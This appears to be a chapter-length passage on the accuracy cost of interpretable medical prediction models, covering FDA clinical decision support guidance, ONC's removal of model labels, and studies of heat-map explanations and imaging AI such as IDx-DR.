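Developers traditionally made a point score by fitting a regression and rounding its weights to whole numbers. Rounding can discard useful information. If three findings each have a weight of 0.4, all three round to zero, although together they matter more than a single finding with a weight of 1.

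Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, instead search for the best whole numbers directly. Their method chooses the points that minimise:

average prediction error + C × number of findings used

The points must be small whole numbers, such as −5 to 5. The prediction error is the one logistic regression minimises, and C sets how much accuracy an extra finding must add to be included. The program can also prove how close its score is to the best possible one under these limits.

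They used the method with Massachusetts General Hospital to predict seizures in intensive-care patients from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The score has six items. Brief rhythmic discharges are worth two points, and a previous seizure and four other features of the recording are worth one each. The risk is:

risk = 1/(1 + e^(3 − score))

A patient with brief rhythmic discharges and a previous seizure scores 3 points and has a 50% risk. With no points, the risk is about 5%. The AUC was about 0.82, which is good for a score that a doctor can add up mentally.

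However, the score depends on neurologists who have trained extensively to recognise patterns in the recordings. It makes only the last step readable, much as the Duke team's credit model did when it used FICO's external risk estimate. A neural network that worked from the raw recordings might find patterns that neurologists have no name for, so the legibility tax for the whole task could be larger than it appears in a comparison based on their findings.

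### Comparisons across medicine

The largest review comparing logistic regression with machine learning on clinical data, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019), found no average difference in performance in fair tests. The reviewers collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that had tried both methods. They checked each of 282 comparisons for five signs of bias, such as using the test patients' data to choose variables. To average the results, they converted each AUC to ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)).

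In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference was 0.00. In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by 0.34. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80, that lead would put machine learning at 0.85. Most of machine learning's apparent advantage may therefore have come from poor testing.

The estimated difference of zero has a margin of error from −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale, so machine learning could score anywhere from 0.77 to 0.83 when logistic regression scores 0.80. The review also counted single decision trees as machine learning. These are often readable, but they did worse than the other methods and lowered the average. Half the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer, which is little data for training a flexible model.

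Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, conclude that the gains from machine learning on tabular clinical data remain inconsistent. They point out that clinical datasets are often small and noisy, with few variables, which favours logistic regression. One study they cite found that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many cases of the outcome per variable as logistic regression does.

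*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) reviewed stroke models and found an average AUC of 0.83 for regressions and 0.81 for machine learning. The machine learning results varied much more, from 0.65 to 0.98. Logistic regression also did slightly better in *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making* (2026), which studied people with HIV. But in *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026), which used 74 variables about surgical patients, boosted trees did clearly better, reaching 0.849, while logistic regression and random forests were between 0.809 and 0.821.

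The gap has opened further for some models trained on whole health records. These are large neural networks that learn from the sequence of a patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs and visits, instead of a table with a few dozen columns. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) gives results from a public benchmark called EHRSHOT, and *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) tested several such models on patients at Columbia University's medical centre:

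| Prediction | Whole-record model | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRSHOT: intensive care, long stay or readmission | 0.824 | 0.774 | 0.719 |
| EHRSHOT: new diagnoses | 0.707 | 0.719 | 0.749 |
| Columbia: death | 0.963 | 0.875 | not given |
| Columbia: long stay | 0.857 | 0.773 | not given |
| Columbia: stroke | 0.863 | 0.872 | not given |

When predicting deaths, boosted trees put the wrong patient first in 12.5% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the whole-record model. But the whole-record models had no advantage for stroke, and on EHRSHOT logistic regression was the best of the three at predicting new diagnoses. Some of these diagnoses are rare, so a large model may have too few examples to learn from.

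Whole-record models also did better in other studies. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), these models predicted cancer three years ahead better than boosted trees did one year ahead, although the trees used only past diagnoses. *Beyond the Clinic* (2025) found that summarising health records with a whole-record model improved predictions for eight of ten outcomes, by 3.3% on average across all ten. Adding data from wearable devices reduced the average advantage to 0.3%, so better data can make up for a simpler summary of the records.

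None of these results cleanly measures how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model, because none includes a carefully built additive model. In the 2015 readmission test, such a model matched boosted trees and beat logistic regression by 0.03. An additive model might also beat logistic regression by 0.03 on EHRSHOT, which would leave a gap of about 0.05 for intensive care, long stays and readmission. That gap is much larger than those on most consumer credit files. It probably reflects information in the order and timing of events, which nobody has yet turned into readable variables.

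A whole record also contains much more about doctors' decisions. In the 2015 readmission model, one patient's six largest risk factors were all drugs, mostly for cancer or the side effects of treating it. Prescriptions like these are excellent predictors because they reflect how ill the doctor thinks the patient is. But a hospital that used such a model to decide who needed treatment could repeat the asthma mistake, and would have to look for the error among thousands of kinds of events instead of 46 variables.

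## The US exemption for clinical software whose basis a clinician can review

Doctors can't search a model trained on whole health records for other mistakes like the asthma rule, so they depend on what the developer tells them about the model. US law gives developers a reason to share this information by exempting software if a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. Without the exemption, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, and its developer may need the FDA's permission to sell it.

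### The four criteria

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016 and added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the main federal statute on drugs and devices. To qualify, a developer must intend its software to do the following:

1. Avoid acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns and signals from systems such as heart monitors.
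2. Display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. Support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first two criteria concern data. In its current guidance, the FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor as a pattern. Software can use a radiologist's written report and remain exempt, but software that analyses the scan itself is a device, however well its developer explains it. This largely limits the exemption to software using data that already have a clinical meaning. On such data, readable models tend to be nearly as accurate as opaque ones.

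Under the fourth criterion, the clinician's review partly replaces the FDA's, because a doctor who can check each recommendation may catch a bad one. But the exemption does not cover software that meets the legal test for the highest-risk class of devices. The health secretary can also remove the exemption from a particular type of software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

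Congress did not define "basis". If a program matches patients to a treatment guideline, the basis is the guideline, and a doctor can look it up. For a neural network, the basis could be the training data, the calculation, the factors that mattered for this patient, or published evidence that supports the advice. A doctor could review some of these without being able to follow the model, so the effect of the exemption depends heavily on how the FDA interprets the word.

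### From the first draft to January 2026

The FDA's first draft guidance, in December 2017, would have limited the exemption to software whose recommendations users could reach on their own, which would have excluded almost any model too complicated to work through by hand. A second draft, in September 2019, put more weight on describing the software's inputs and logic in plain language. The FDA also proposed not to enforce device rules against some software that clinicians could not review, if it only informed care for non-serious conditions.

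In its final guidance of September 2022, the FDA dropped that leniency and also interpreted the third criterion narrowly. According to the law firm Covington, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options, and treated software as a device if it gave a specific output or supported an urgent decision. A program that calculated a patient's risk of a disease could therefore lose the exemption even if its arithmetic was simple. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA was imposing conditions that Congress had not written.

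The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic and software that estimates the risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant. Cooley notes that risk scores are no longer strictly barred but are not always acceptable.

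This leniency is weaker than an exemption. Covington points out that the FDA has said only that it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software, and has not changed its reading of the statute. The FDA also has not defined "clinically appropriate". The consultancy Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* suggests thinking of the output as a list that may have only one item. If a doctor could reasonably choose between two drugs and the software names only one, it is still a device.

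The FDA also moved its exclusion of urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review anything. The current version, reissued on 29 January, removed a leftover reference to urgent decisions from the discussion of the third criterion. In practice, little has changed since 2022. Software that predicts a heart attack or stroke within 24 hours is a device, as is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

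This exclusion stems from a concern about automation bias, which the FDA defines as people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software did not prompt them. The FDA says the tendency grows when people have to act quickly. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA's only citation for the problem is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute.

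The concern could still be valid despite the article's age, but the FDA applies it regardless of how long a review would take. A doctor can check a six-item points score in seconds, while a report on a neural network might take an hour to read. Software that uses either one to set off a sepsis alarm is a device. A developer of urgent alerts therefore can't get the exemption by making its model easier to read.

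People do sometimes overrule software when reviewing it is their job. In a Medicare pilot in Texas, an AI system approved 62% of requests for coverage of treatments, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the system had not. But those reviewers were checking paperwork, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a doctor would respond to an alert during a busy shift.

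### Documentation instead of a readable model

The FDA now recommends that a developer who wants to meet the fourth criterion provide four kinds of information:

- The purpose of the software, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for.
- The medical information it needs as input, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain each item, why it is relevant and how good the data must be.
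- A plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm. This includes the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether it suits their own patients.
- Relevant facts about the patient in question, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

These recommendations apply to both simple and complex software, even if the developer keeps its method secret. The FDA lists machine learning among the methods a developer might summarise. The guidance is not binding, so a developer can use another approach that satisfies the statute. It doesn't limit the exemption to interpretable models, so good documentation can largely substitute for a readable model.

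A simple method does not guarantee the exemption. Two of the FDA's examples describe programs that work nearly the same way. Each searches a database of clinical studies for patients like the one being treated, then ranks the approved drugs by how well they worked. The program for cancer drugs is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The program for depression treatments does neither, so it is a device.

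In another example, a model trained on 100,000 cases suggests what to do after a mammogram. It uses the radiologist's report instead of the image, and its developer explains its purpose and summarizes its performance. The FDA still treats it as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the training and validation data, and does not tell the doctor which variables most influenced the recommendation.

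The developer could fix all three without replacing the model by publishing the list of inputs, describing the patients at each of the 10 clinical sites and using Shapley values to show the main variables for each patient. The FDA says clinicians will find it helpful to understand clearly how the software applied its logic to the patient, but does not say how faithful an explanation must be. A developer could therefore meet the recommendation with a list of main variables that has the same weaknesses as the computed reasons in refusal letters.

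The FDA also warns developers against giving clinicians too much information. It wants the facts most relevant to the decision to come first, with further detail available. Covington expects developers of complex models to struggle with this balance, since a summary short enough to use may leave out the detail a clinician would need in order to disagree.

### One risk estimate from two models

One of the FDA's examples of tolerated software predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. Suppose one company builds this as an invented points score, and a patient called Walter gets these points:

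| Input | Possible points | Walter |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Obese 1; otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Smoking | Never 0; former 1; current 3 | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | Under 130 0; 130 to 149 1; 150 or more 2 | 2 |
| BNP | Normal 0; raised 2; very high 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 |

In the company's validation study, 12% of people with 6 points had a heart attack or stroke within five years. A second company trains a neural network on the same four inputs, and it also puts Walter's risk at 12%. The criteria apply to the two products as follows:

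| Criterion | Points score | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met, because BNP is a finished test result | Met for the same reason |
| Medical information | Met, because all four inputs have an accepted clinical meaning | Met for the same reason |
| Recommendation to a professional | One number, which the FDA tolerates | One number, which the FDA tolerates |
| Reviewable basis | Met if the company shows the points and describes the study behind them | Probably met if the company describes the data and testing and shows what mattered for Walter |

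Only the fourth row differs, and both companies have to supply documents to meet the requirement in that row. If the first company published its points but not where they came from, a doctor could follow the addition without knowing whether the result applied to patients like Walter.

The points score is still easier to question. Suppose Walter has kidney disease, which can raise BNP even when the heart is healthy. His doctor can subtract the 2 points for BNP and see that a score of 4 corresponds to a risk of, say, 7%. His true risk may be different, but she now knows roughly how much the estimate depends on the doubtful test. The second company's screen might show her that BNP contributed most to the 12%. She would then know to be careful, but not what the risk would be with a normal result. The company could solve this by letting her change an input and run the network again.

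That works well with four inputs, but with 300 the doctor would not know which ones to change. The company would also have to explain the relevance and quality requirements of every input, and show that accepted sources support its relevance. If either company added genetic variants with no established link to the diagnosis, its product would become a device. A model that reads a patient's whole record, with thousands of kinds of events, would have great difficulty qualifying.

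The exemption therefore restricts a model's inputs more than how the model combines them. On four familiar measurements, a neural network probably predicts little better than a good points score, so the legibility tax is small and the second company gains little from its opaque model. The larger gains in medicine have come from data that are hard to document in this way, and a developer that wants them will usually have to accept device regulation.

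### What developers did

Nobody can count how many developers simplified their models, wrote better documentation or chose device regulation. A company that considers its software exempt does not have to register it with the FDA, so there is no public list of such software. The best-known case is a sepsis model from Epic, a leading American supplier of electronic health records. Hundreds of hospitals used the model without any FDA review of its accuracy.

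Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case.

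Epic's model was a logistic regression, which a specialist can read. Its main problem was that Epic kept it proprietary and published little about its performance. Reading the weights might have raised some doubts, but only a test on local patients could have shown that the AUC at Michigan was 0.63. For this model, the validation results that the FDA now recommends publishing would have been more useful to hospitals than a simpler formula, provided they came from hospitals other than those that supplied the training data.

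One test at one university does not show how well the model worked elsewhere, and other teams might define sepsis differently. The case shows that software could reach many hospitals while the FDA was still drafting its guidance, without an official review and with little for clinicians to review themselves. It is not evidence that a developer chose an opaque model and escaped regulation by documenting it. Under the current text, a sepsis alarm like Epic's is a device.

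Many hospitals have not tested their predictive models themselves. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those got them from their health-record supplier. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local data and 44% had checked for bias. These figures come from a 2023 survey and cover all predictive models, including some for scheduling and billing, so they don't measure how many hospitals relied on exempt clinical software.

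Developers now also sell language models to doctors as a source of clinical advice, and their legal status is uncertain. Hardian Health gives the example of OpenEvidence, a tool that answers medical questions. If a doctor asks for general information, the answer may resemble a textbook entry, but if the doctor describes a particular patient, the tool may give one specific diagnosis, which could make it a medical device. The developer can't easily control which happens, because users can type whatever they like.

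The FDA presented its 2026 revision as a step forward for AI, but Covington notes that the guidance does not explain how chatbots for clinicians could meet the criteria. The fourth criterion, that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, is especially hard to apply. If a chatbot cites a treatment guideline, the doctor can check whether the guideline supports the advice. This may satisfy the criterion, even though the doctor learns nothing about how the model arrived at the advice. But reading the guideline may not reveal that the model misunderstood the patient's history or ignored a better treatment.

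### The rise and removal of a federal label

For two years, a separate rule has required documentation for many of the same tools, whether or not they are devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In a 2021 survey cited in the Federal Register (2025), 96% of hospitals reported having certified software.

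Certified software had to meet a new standard for decision support from 1 January 2025, according to a timeline from ONC (2023). If the software supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission score, the developer had to give users 31 "source attributes". These included the tool's developer and funder, intended use, training data, known risks, performance and maintenance plans. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association. Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools.

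People often called the result a model card or a nutrition label. It described the model in general and did not have to explain individual predictions. A logistic regression and a neural network needed the same label, so the rule gave developers no direct reason to prefer the readable one. But the label would have given a hospital some of the information it lacked about Epic's sepsis model, including a performance statement to compare with its own results.

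ONC proposed to remove the requirement in December 2025, less than a year after it took effect. According to Healthcare Dive, ONC said there was no public evidence that the labels had improved patient care, for example by leading hospitals to drop untested algorithms. That was true but not very informative, because hospitals had had little time to change their purchasing, and nobody had to report deciding against a tool. The California Attorney General (2026) urged ONC to keep the labels, and Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed removing them.

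ONC went ahead with removing the labels. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the agency cut only 14 of its 60 certification criteria, after proposing to cut 34. The final rule still removes both the source attributes and the risk management requirement. It was published on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from GAO, the federal audit office. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government expects to save developers $1.55 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the labels cost.

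One of ONC's reasons also raises a problem for the FDA's exemption. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC found clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients. The fourth criterion relies on clinicians to review the basis for a recommendation. If they seldom do, a developer can satisfy the FDA with documents that few clinicians read, and the exemption will remove official review with little to replace it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the FDA also wants facts about the individual patient to appear with the recommendation, where a doctor is more likely to see them than on a separate label.

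Some commenters told ONC that bedside clinicians were never the main readers. A hospital's purchasing and safety committees have more time and can reject a tool before anyone uses it. This seems right, so the documentation the FDA recommends may help those committees more than bedside clinicians, although the statute mentions only the professional who receives the software's recommendation.

ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against health care discrimination. But many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's device review. Their developers still have a reason to document them, because the exemption depends on the fourth criterion. The FDA's list overlaps heavily with the 31 attributes. However, developers decide for themselves whether their software is exempt, whereas ONC could check through its certification programme whether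 a label existed. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the same information in their purchase contracts and to ask for it again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small hospital that buys its models with its record system may have to accept what the supplier offers.

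## Opaque imaging devices cleared on test results

Software that analyses images can't use the exemption for reviewable clinical software. The FDA judges these products mainly by how well they perform in tests, so it has cleared many neural networks that nobody can read.

### Routes to the American market

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three routes to market. For a moderate-risk device, the developer usually files a 510(k) notification, which must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, the developer can make a De Novo request. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's public list in July 2025, of which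 96% had come through 510(k).

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists what a developer should submit: a description of the model, its training data and its risks, validation results, and a plan for monitoring the device in use. It also suggests collecting evidence on whether the device works similarly well for people of different races, sexes and ages. It does not require an interpretable model, and treats transparency mostly as a matter of labelling. McDermott's *FDA Reveals AI Development Cheat Sheet via Draft Guidances* explains that users should learn about the model's proper use and limitations, and that the FDA encourages model cards, which are much like the labels that ONC is removing from health-record software.

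It is also still a proposal. The FDA published it in January 2025 and still marked it as a draft in July 2026. The agency's device centre put the final version on its lower-priority list for 2026. A separate set of transparency principles, issued by the FDA with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024, lists a device's logic among the things users should know, but only "when available".

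The FDA has been much firmer about testing. In October 2025 a petition on behalf of the company Harrison.ai asked it to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review if they met certain conditions. RSNA, the main North American radiology society, objected that companies had trained most imaging models only on past records and that prospective trials were scarce. The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. One reason, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that over several years the agency had put on hold every submission it later cleared under one product code, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the developers of these devices already had a similar one on the market.

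The petition had argued that radiologists would readily notice a faulty device because they look at the same images. The FDA disagreed, because a radiologist often cannot tell without a biopsy whether a suspicious spot marked by software on a mammogram is cancer. This reasoning is in tension with the exemption for clinical software, which relies on a clinician to catch bad advice. Treating the two differently may be defensible, since a doctor can look up a treatment guideline but has nothing comparable to check a mammogram against.

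The FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive, because the agency finds devices mainly by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms. The models are also getting larger. In September 2026 DeepHealth announced clearance of a chest X-ray detector built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that a developer adapts to particular tasks (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026)). By June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, and in August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate such devices.

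### A readable design for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's small blood vessels caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of American patients have the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets staff in an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the retina and get a result within minutes. In April 2018 it became the first device in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image.

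*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system modelled on how an eye doctor works. One set of detectors checks whether four photographs are sharp enough. Others look for lesions that doctors have associated with the disease for more than a century, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. A separate algorithm then combines the detectors' outputs and reports whether "more than mild" disease was detected.

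Only the middle of this process is readable. An engineer can see which lesions the system found, but the nurse and the patient see only the final result. Most of the detectors are neural networks trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images, and nobody can follow how one of them recognises a haemorrhage. The company had already given up some readability for accuracy by using neural networks in the detectors, because they performed substantially better than its older methods.

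The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at 10 primary care sites in 2017. Staff who had no experience photographing eyes received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and scans of the same eyes, and a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without knowing the software's results. An outside contractor kept the software locked so the company couldn't alter it. The company and the FDA had agreed in advance that the trial must rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less and a specificity of 77.5% or less. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears.

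The software gave a usable result for 819 people. It flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. Another 40 people had no complete grading from the reading centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still high enough to pass.

Abràmoff and colleagues, who include the company's founder, argue that lesion detectors should reduce racial bias, because a haemorrhage looks the same in everyone. They found no significant difference in sensitivity by race. But with only 198 cases, the trial could easily have missed a gap of 10 percentage points between Black and other patients.

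A better argument for the design is that the cause of an error is easier to find than it would be in a network that goes straight from the photograph to a diagnosis. For example, the software raised more false alarms in people under 65. Young retinas often have a shiny membrane, and the team suggests that the system mistakes it for fatty deposits. A developer who knows which detector is at fault can retrain it.

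### Comparing it with rivals

EyeArt, a competing system, has reported higher sensitivity, according to *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease*, a 2025 review. The table sets its figures beside several for IDx-DR:

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, 2017 trial | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| Nearly identical version, laboratory images | 97% | 87% |
| IDx-DR, Dutch study, depending on grading standard | 79% to 91% | 85% to 94% |
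| EyeArt | 96% | 88% |

Suppose 1,000 people are screened and 240 have the disease. At the rates in the first and last rows, EyeArt would catch about 21 more of the 240 than IDx-DR and send about 20 more healthy people to a specialist. The companies' choice of thresholds could explain part of the difference. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for credit scores, the two pairs of figures correspond to AUCs of about 0.96 and 0.98, so thresholds would not explain all of it.

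But the other rows show that such a comparison can prove little. IDx-DR's sensitivity was about 10 points lower in the trial than in the laboratory, a larger difference than the gap between the two products. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute this partly to the trial's stricter reference, since the reading centre had images of more than twice as much of the retina as the software did. In the Dutch study, cited in the 2026 review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, changing only the grading standard changed sensitivity by 12 points. The products also use different training images, so even a matched trial would compare two companies' work as a whole.

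A laboratory comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the design. Gulshan and colleagues at Google (2016) trained a network on about 128,000 whole retinal photographs, giving it experts' grades but no information about lesions. On Messidor-2, a public set of French images, it had an AUC of 0.990, compared with 0.980 for the lesion-based system. The two teams used different experts to grade the images, and Abràmoff and colleagues note that 0.980 was statistically indistinguishable from perfect, given how often experts disagree. The lesion-based design therefore lost very little accuracy, if any, on these images. The loss could be larger on harder images, or for diseases whose signs doctors have catalogued less thoroughly.

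Testing several products on the same patients removes some of these problems. Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven systems from five companies on photographs of nearly 24,000 American veterans, and sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. Products sold for the same purpose can therefore differ far more than the two designs did on Messidor-2. The results cannot show whether design mattered, because Lee and colleagues did not reveal which company made which system. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies that tested another rival, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients, again against a reading centre's grades.

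EyeArt reached the market in 2020 through a 510(k) that named IDx-DR as the existing product. It had to match IDx-DR's intended use and performance, but the FDA did not require rivals to copy the readable design.

### What heat maps show

Developers of opaque image readers often add a heat map, a post-hoc explanation that colours the parts of an image with the most effect on the output. Saporta and colleagues tested seven ways of making these maps in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). Two radiologists outlined the signs of 10 conditions on chest X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists marked the same images to show how closely experts agree.

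The team scored each map on whether its hottest point fell inside the outline and on overlap, which is the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover together. If a radiologist outlines 100 pixels and a map highlights 300, including 80 of those 100, the overlap is 80/320, or 0.25. That map's hottest point could still fall inside the outline.

All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The best, Grad-CAM, fell furthest behind on small or irregularly shaped abnormalities, the ones a doctor is most likely to want help finding. It did better when the network was more confident.

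A map may disagree with radiologists because it misrepresents what the network used, or because it accurately shows that the network used the wrong part of the image, which would be a valuable warning. Agreement with radiologists therefore doesn't test whether a map is faithful to the network. Arun and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing faithfulness. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which should completely change any faithful map, and also compared maps from repeated training runs. Each of the eight methods they studied failed at least one of their tests.

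### Trials with clinicians

An imperfect explanation might still help a doctor notice that a model is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023, *JAMA*) tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians, who judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician judged two cases alone, then six with advice from a model that was biased in three of them. One biased model, for example, gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

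| Advice | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

Showing clinicians heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that difference could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be systematically biased. The experiment used online cases rather than real patients, and a hospital that trained its staff to read heat maps might do better. Still, the results give little reason to expect an ordinary clinician to catch a model's fault from a heat map.

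Explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw the relevant area marked on the image, and others saw a similar case from the past. When the advice was right, the physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with the marked area and 85.3% with the similar case. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. Marking the image mainly led physicians to accept the advice, which helps only if the advice is usually correct.

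Results from 2025 are more favourable to explanations, but the gains are small. Chanda and colleagues had 76 dermatologists diagnose skin lesions, and found that explanations in dermatologists' own terms raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the AI's answer alone. Nicolson and colleagues asked sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from scans. Seeing a model's estimate cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding an explanation based on similar scans cut it to 14.3, but this further improvement was not significant, and some sonographers did worse with the explanation.

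None of these trials tested a model that clinicians could read in full, such as the additive model of pneumonia deaths. The closest evidence comes from outside medicine, where Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked members of the public to price apartments with a model's help. Those who could see its simple formula were less likely to correct its large mistakes, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them. Doctors have more relevant knowledge and more at stake, but this result should lower expectations that users will routinely find errors like the asthma rule, which researchers found while examining the model itself rather than treating patients.

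### The argument for validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (2021) that regulators and hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead of explanations of individual decisions. A heat map shows which area of an image influenced a network's output, but not which feature in that area mattered. If the map highlights the lower left lung, a doctor may assume that the network detected signs of pneumonia, when it may have responded to something else in the same area. Like Rudin, they object that readers can't tell when a post-hoc explanation is wrong, so it can't provide assurance about an individual patient. Developers can still use explanations across many cases to look for faults.

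They add that medicine already accepts treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials showed that it did. The comparison is helpful but too favourable to software, because a tablet has the same contents in every hospital, while the images a network receives depend on the scanner, the staff and the mix of patients.

Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to find pneumonia on X-rays from two American institutions. About 34% of the patients at one had pneumonia, compared with 1% at the other. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions but only 0.815 on images from a third. Another network could identify which institution an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861, so the first network could have gained much of its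 apparent skill by recognizing the institution rather than signs of pneumonia.

Testing in more places can expose a shortcut, as it did at the third hospital, but only if the shortcut is absent somewhere. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) studied a network that detected a collapsed lung with an AUC of 0.87. Most of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, who still needed the diagnosis. Like the asthma pattern, this shortcut came from treatment that patients get everywhere, so testing the network at more hospitals would only have confirmed the 0.87.

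Testing the untreated patients separately reveals the fault at once, but somebody has to think of doing it. Explanations are most useful for suggesting such tests. If heat maps kept highlighting drains, a developer would know which group to test, even if no single map were reliable. But Ghassemi and colleagues are right that the doctor is the wrong person to give the heat map to. Their criticism applies much less to IDx-DR's lesion detectors, which are part of the calculation rather than an explanation produced afterwards.

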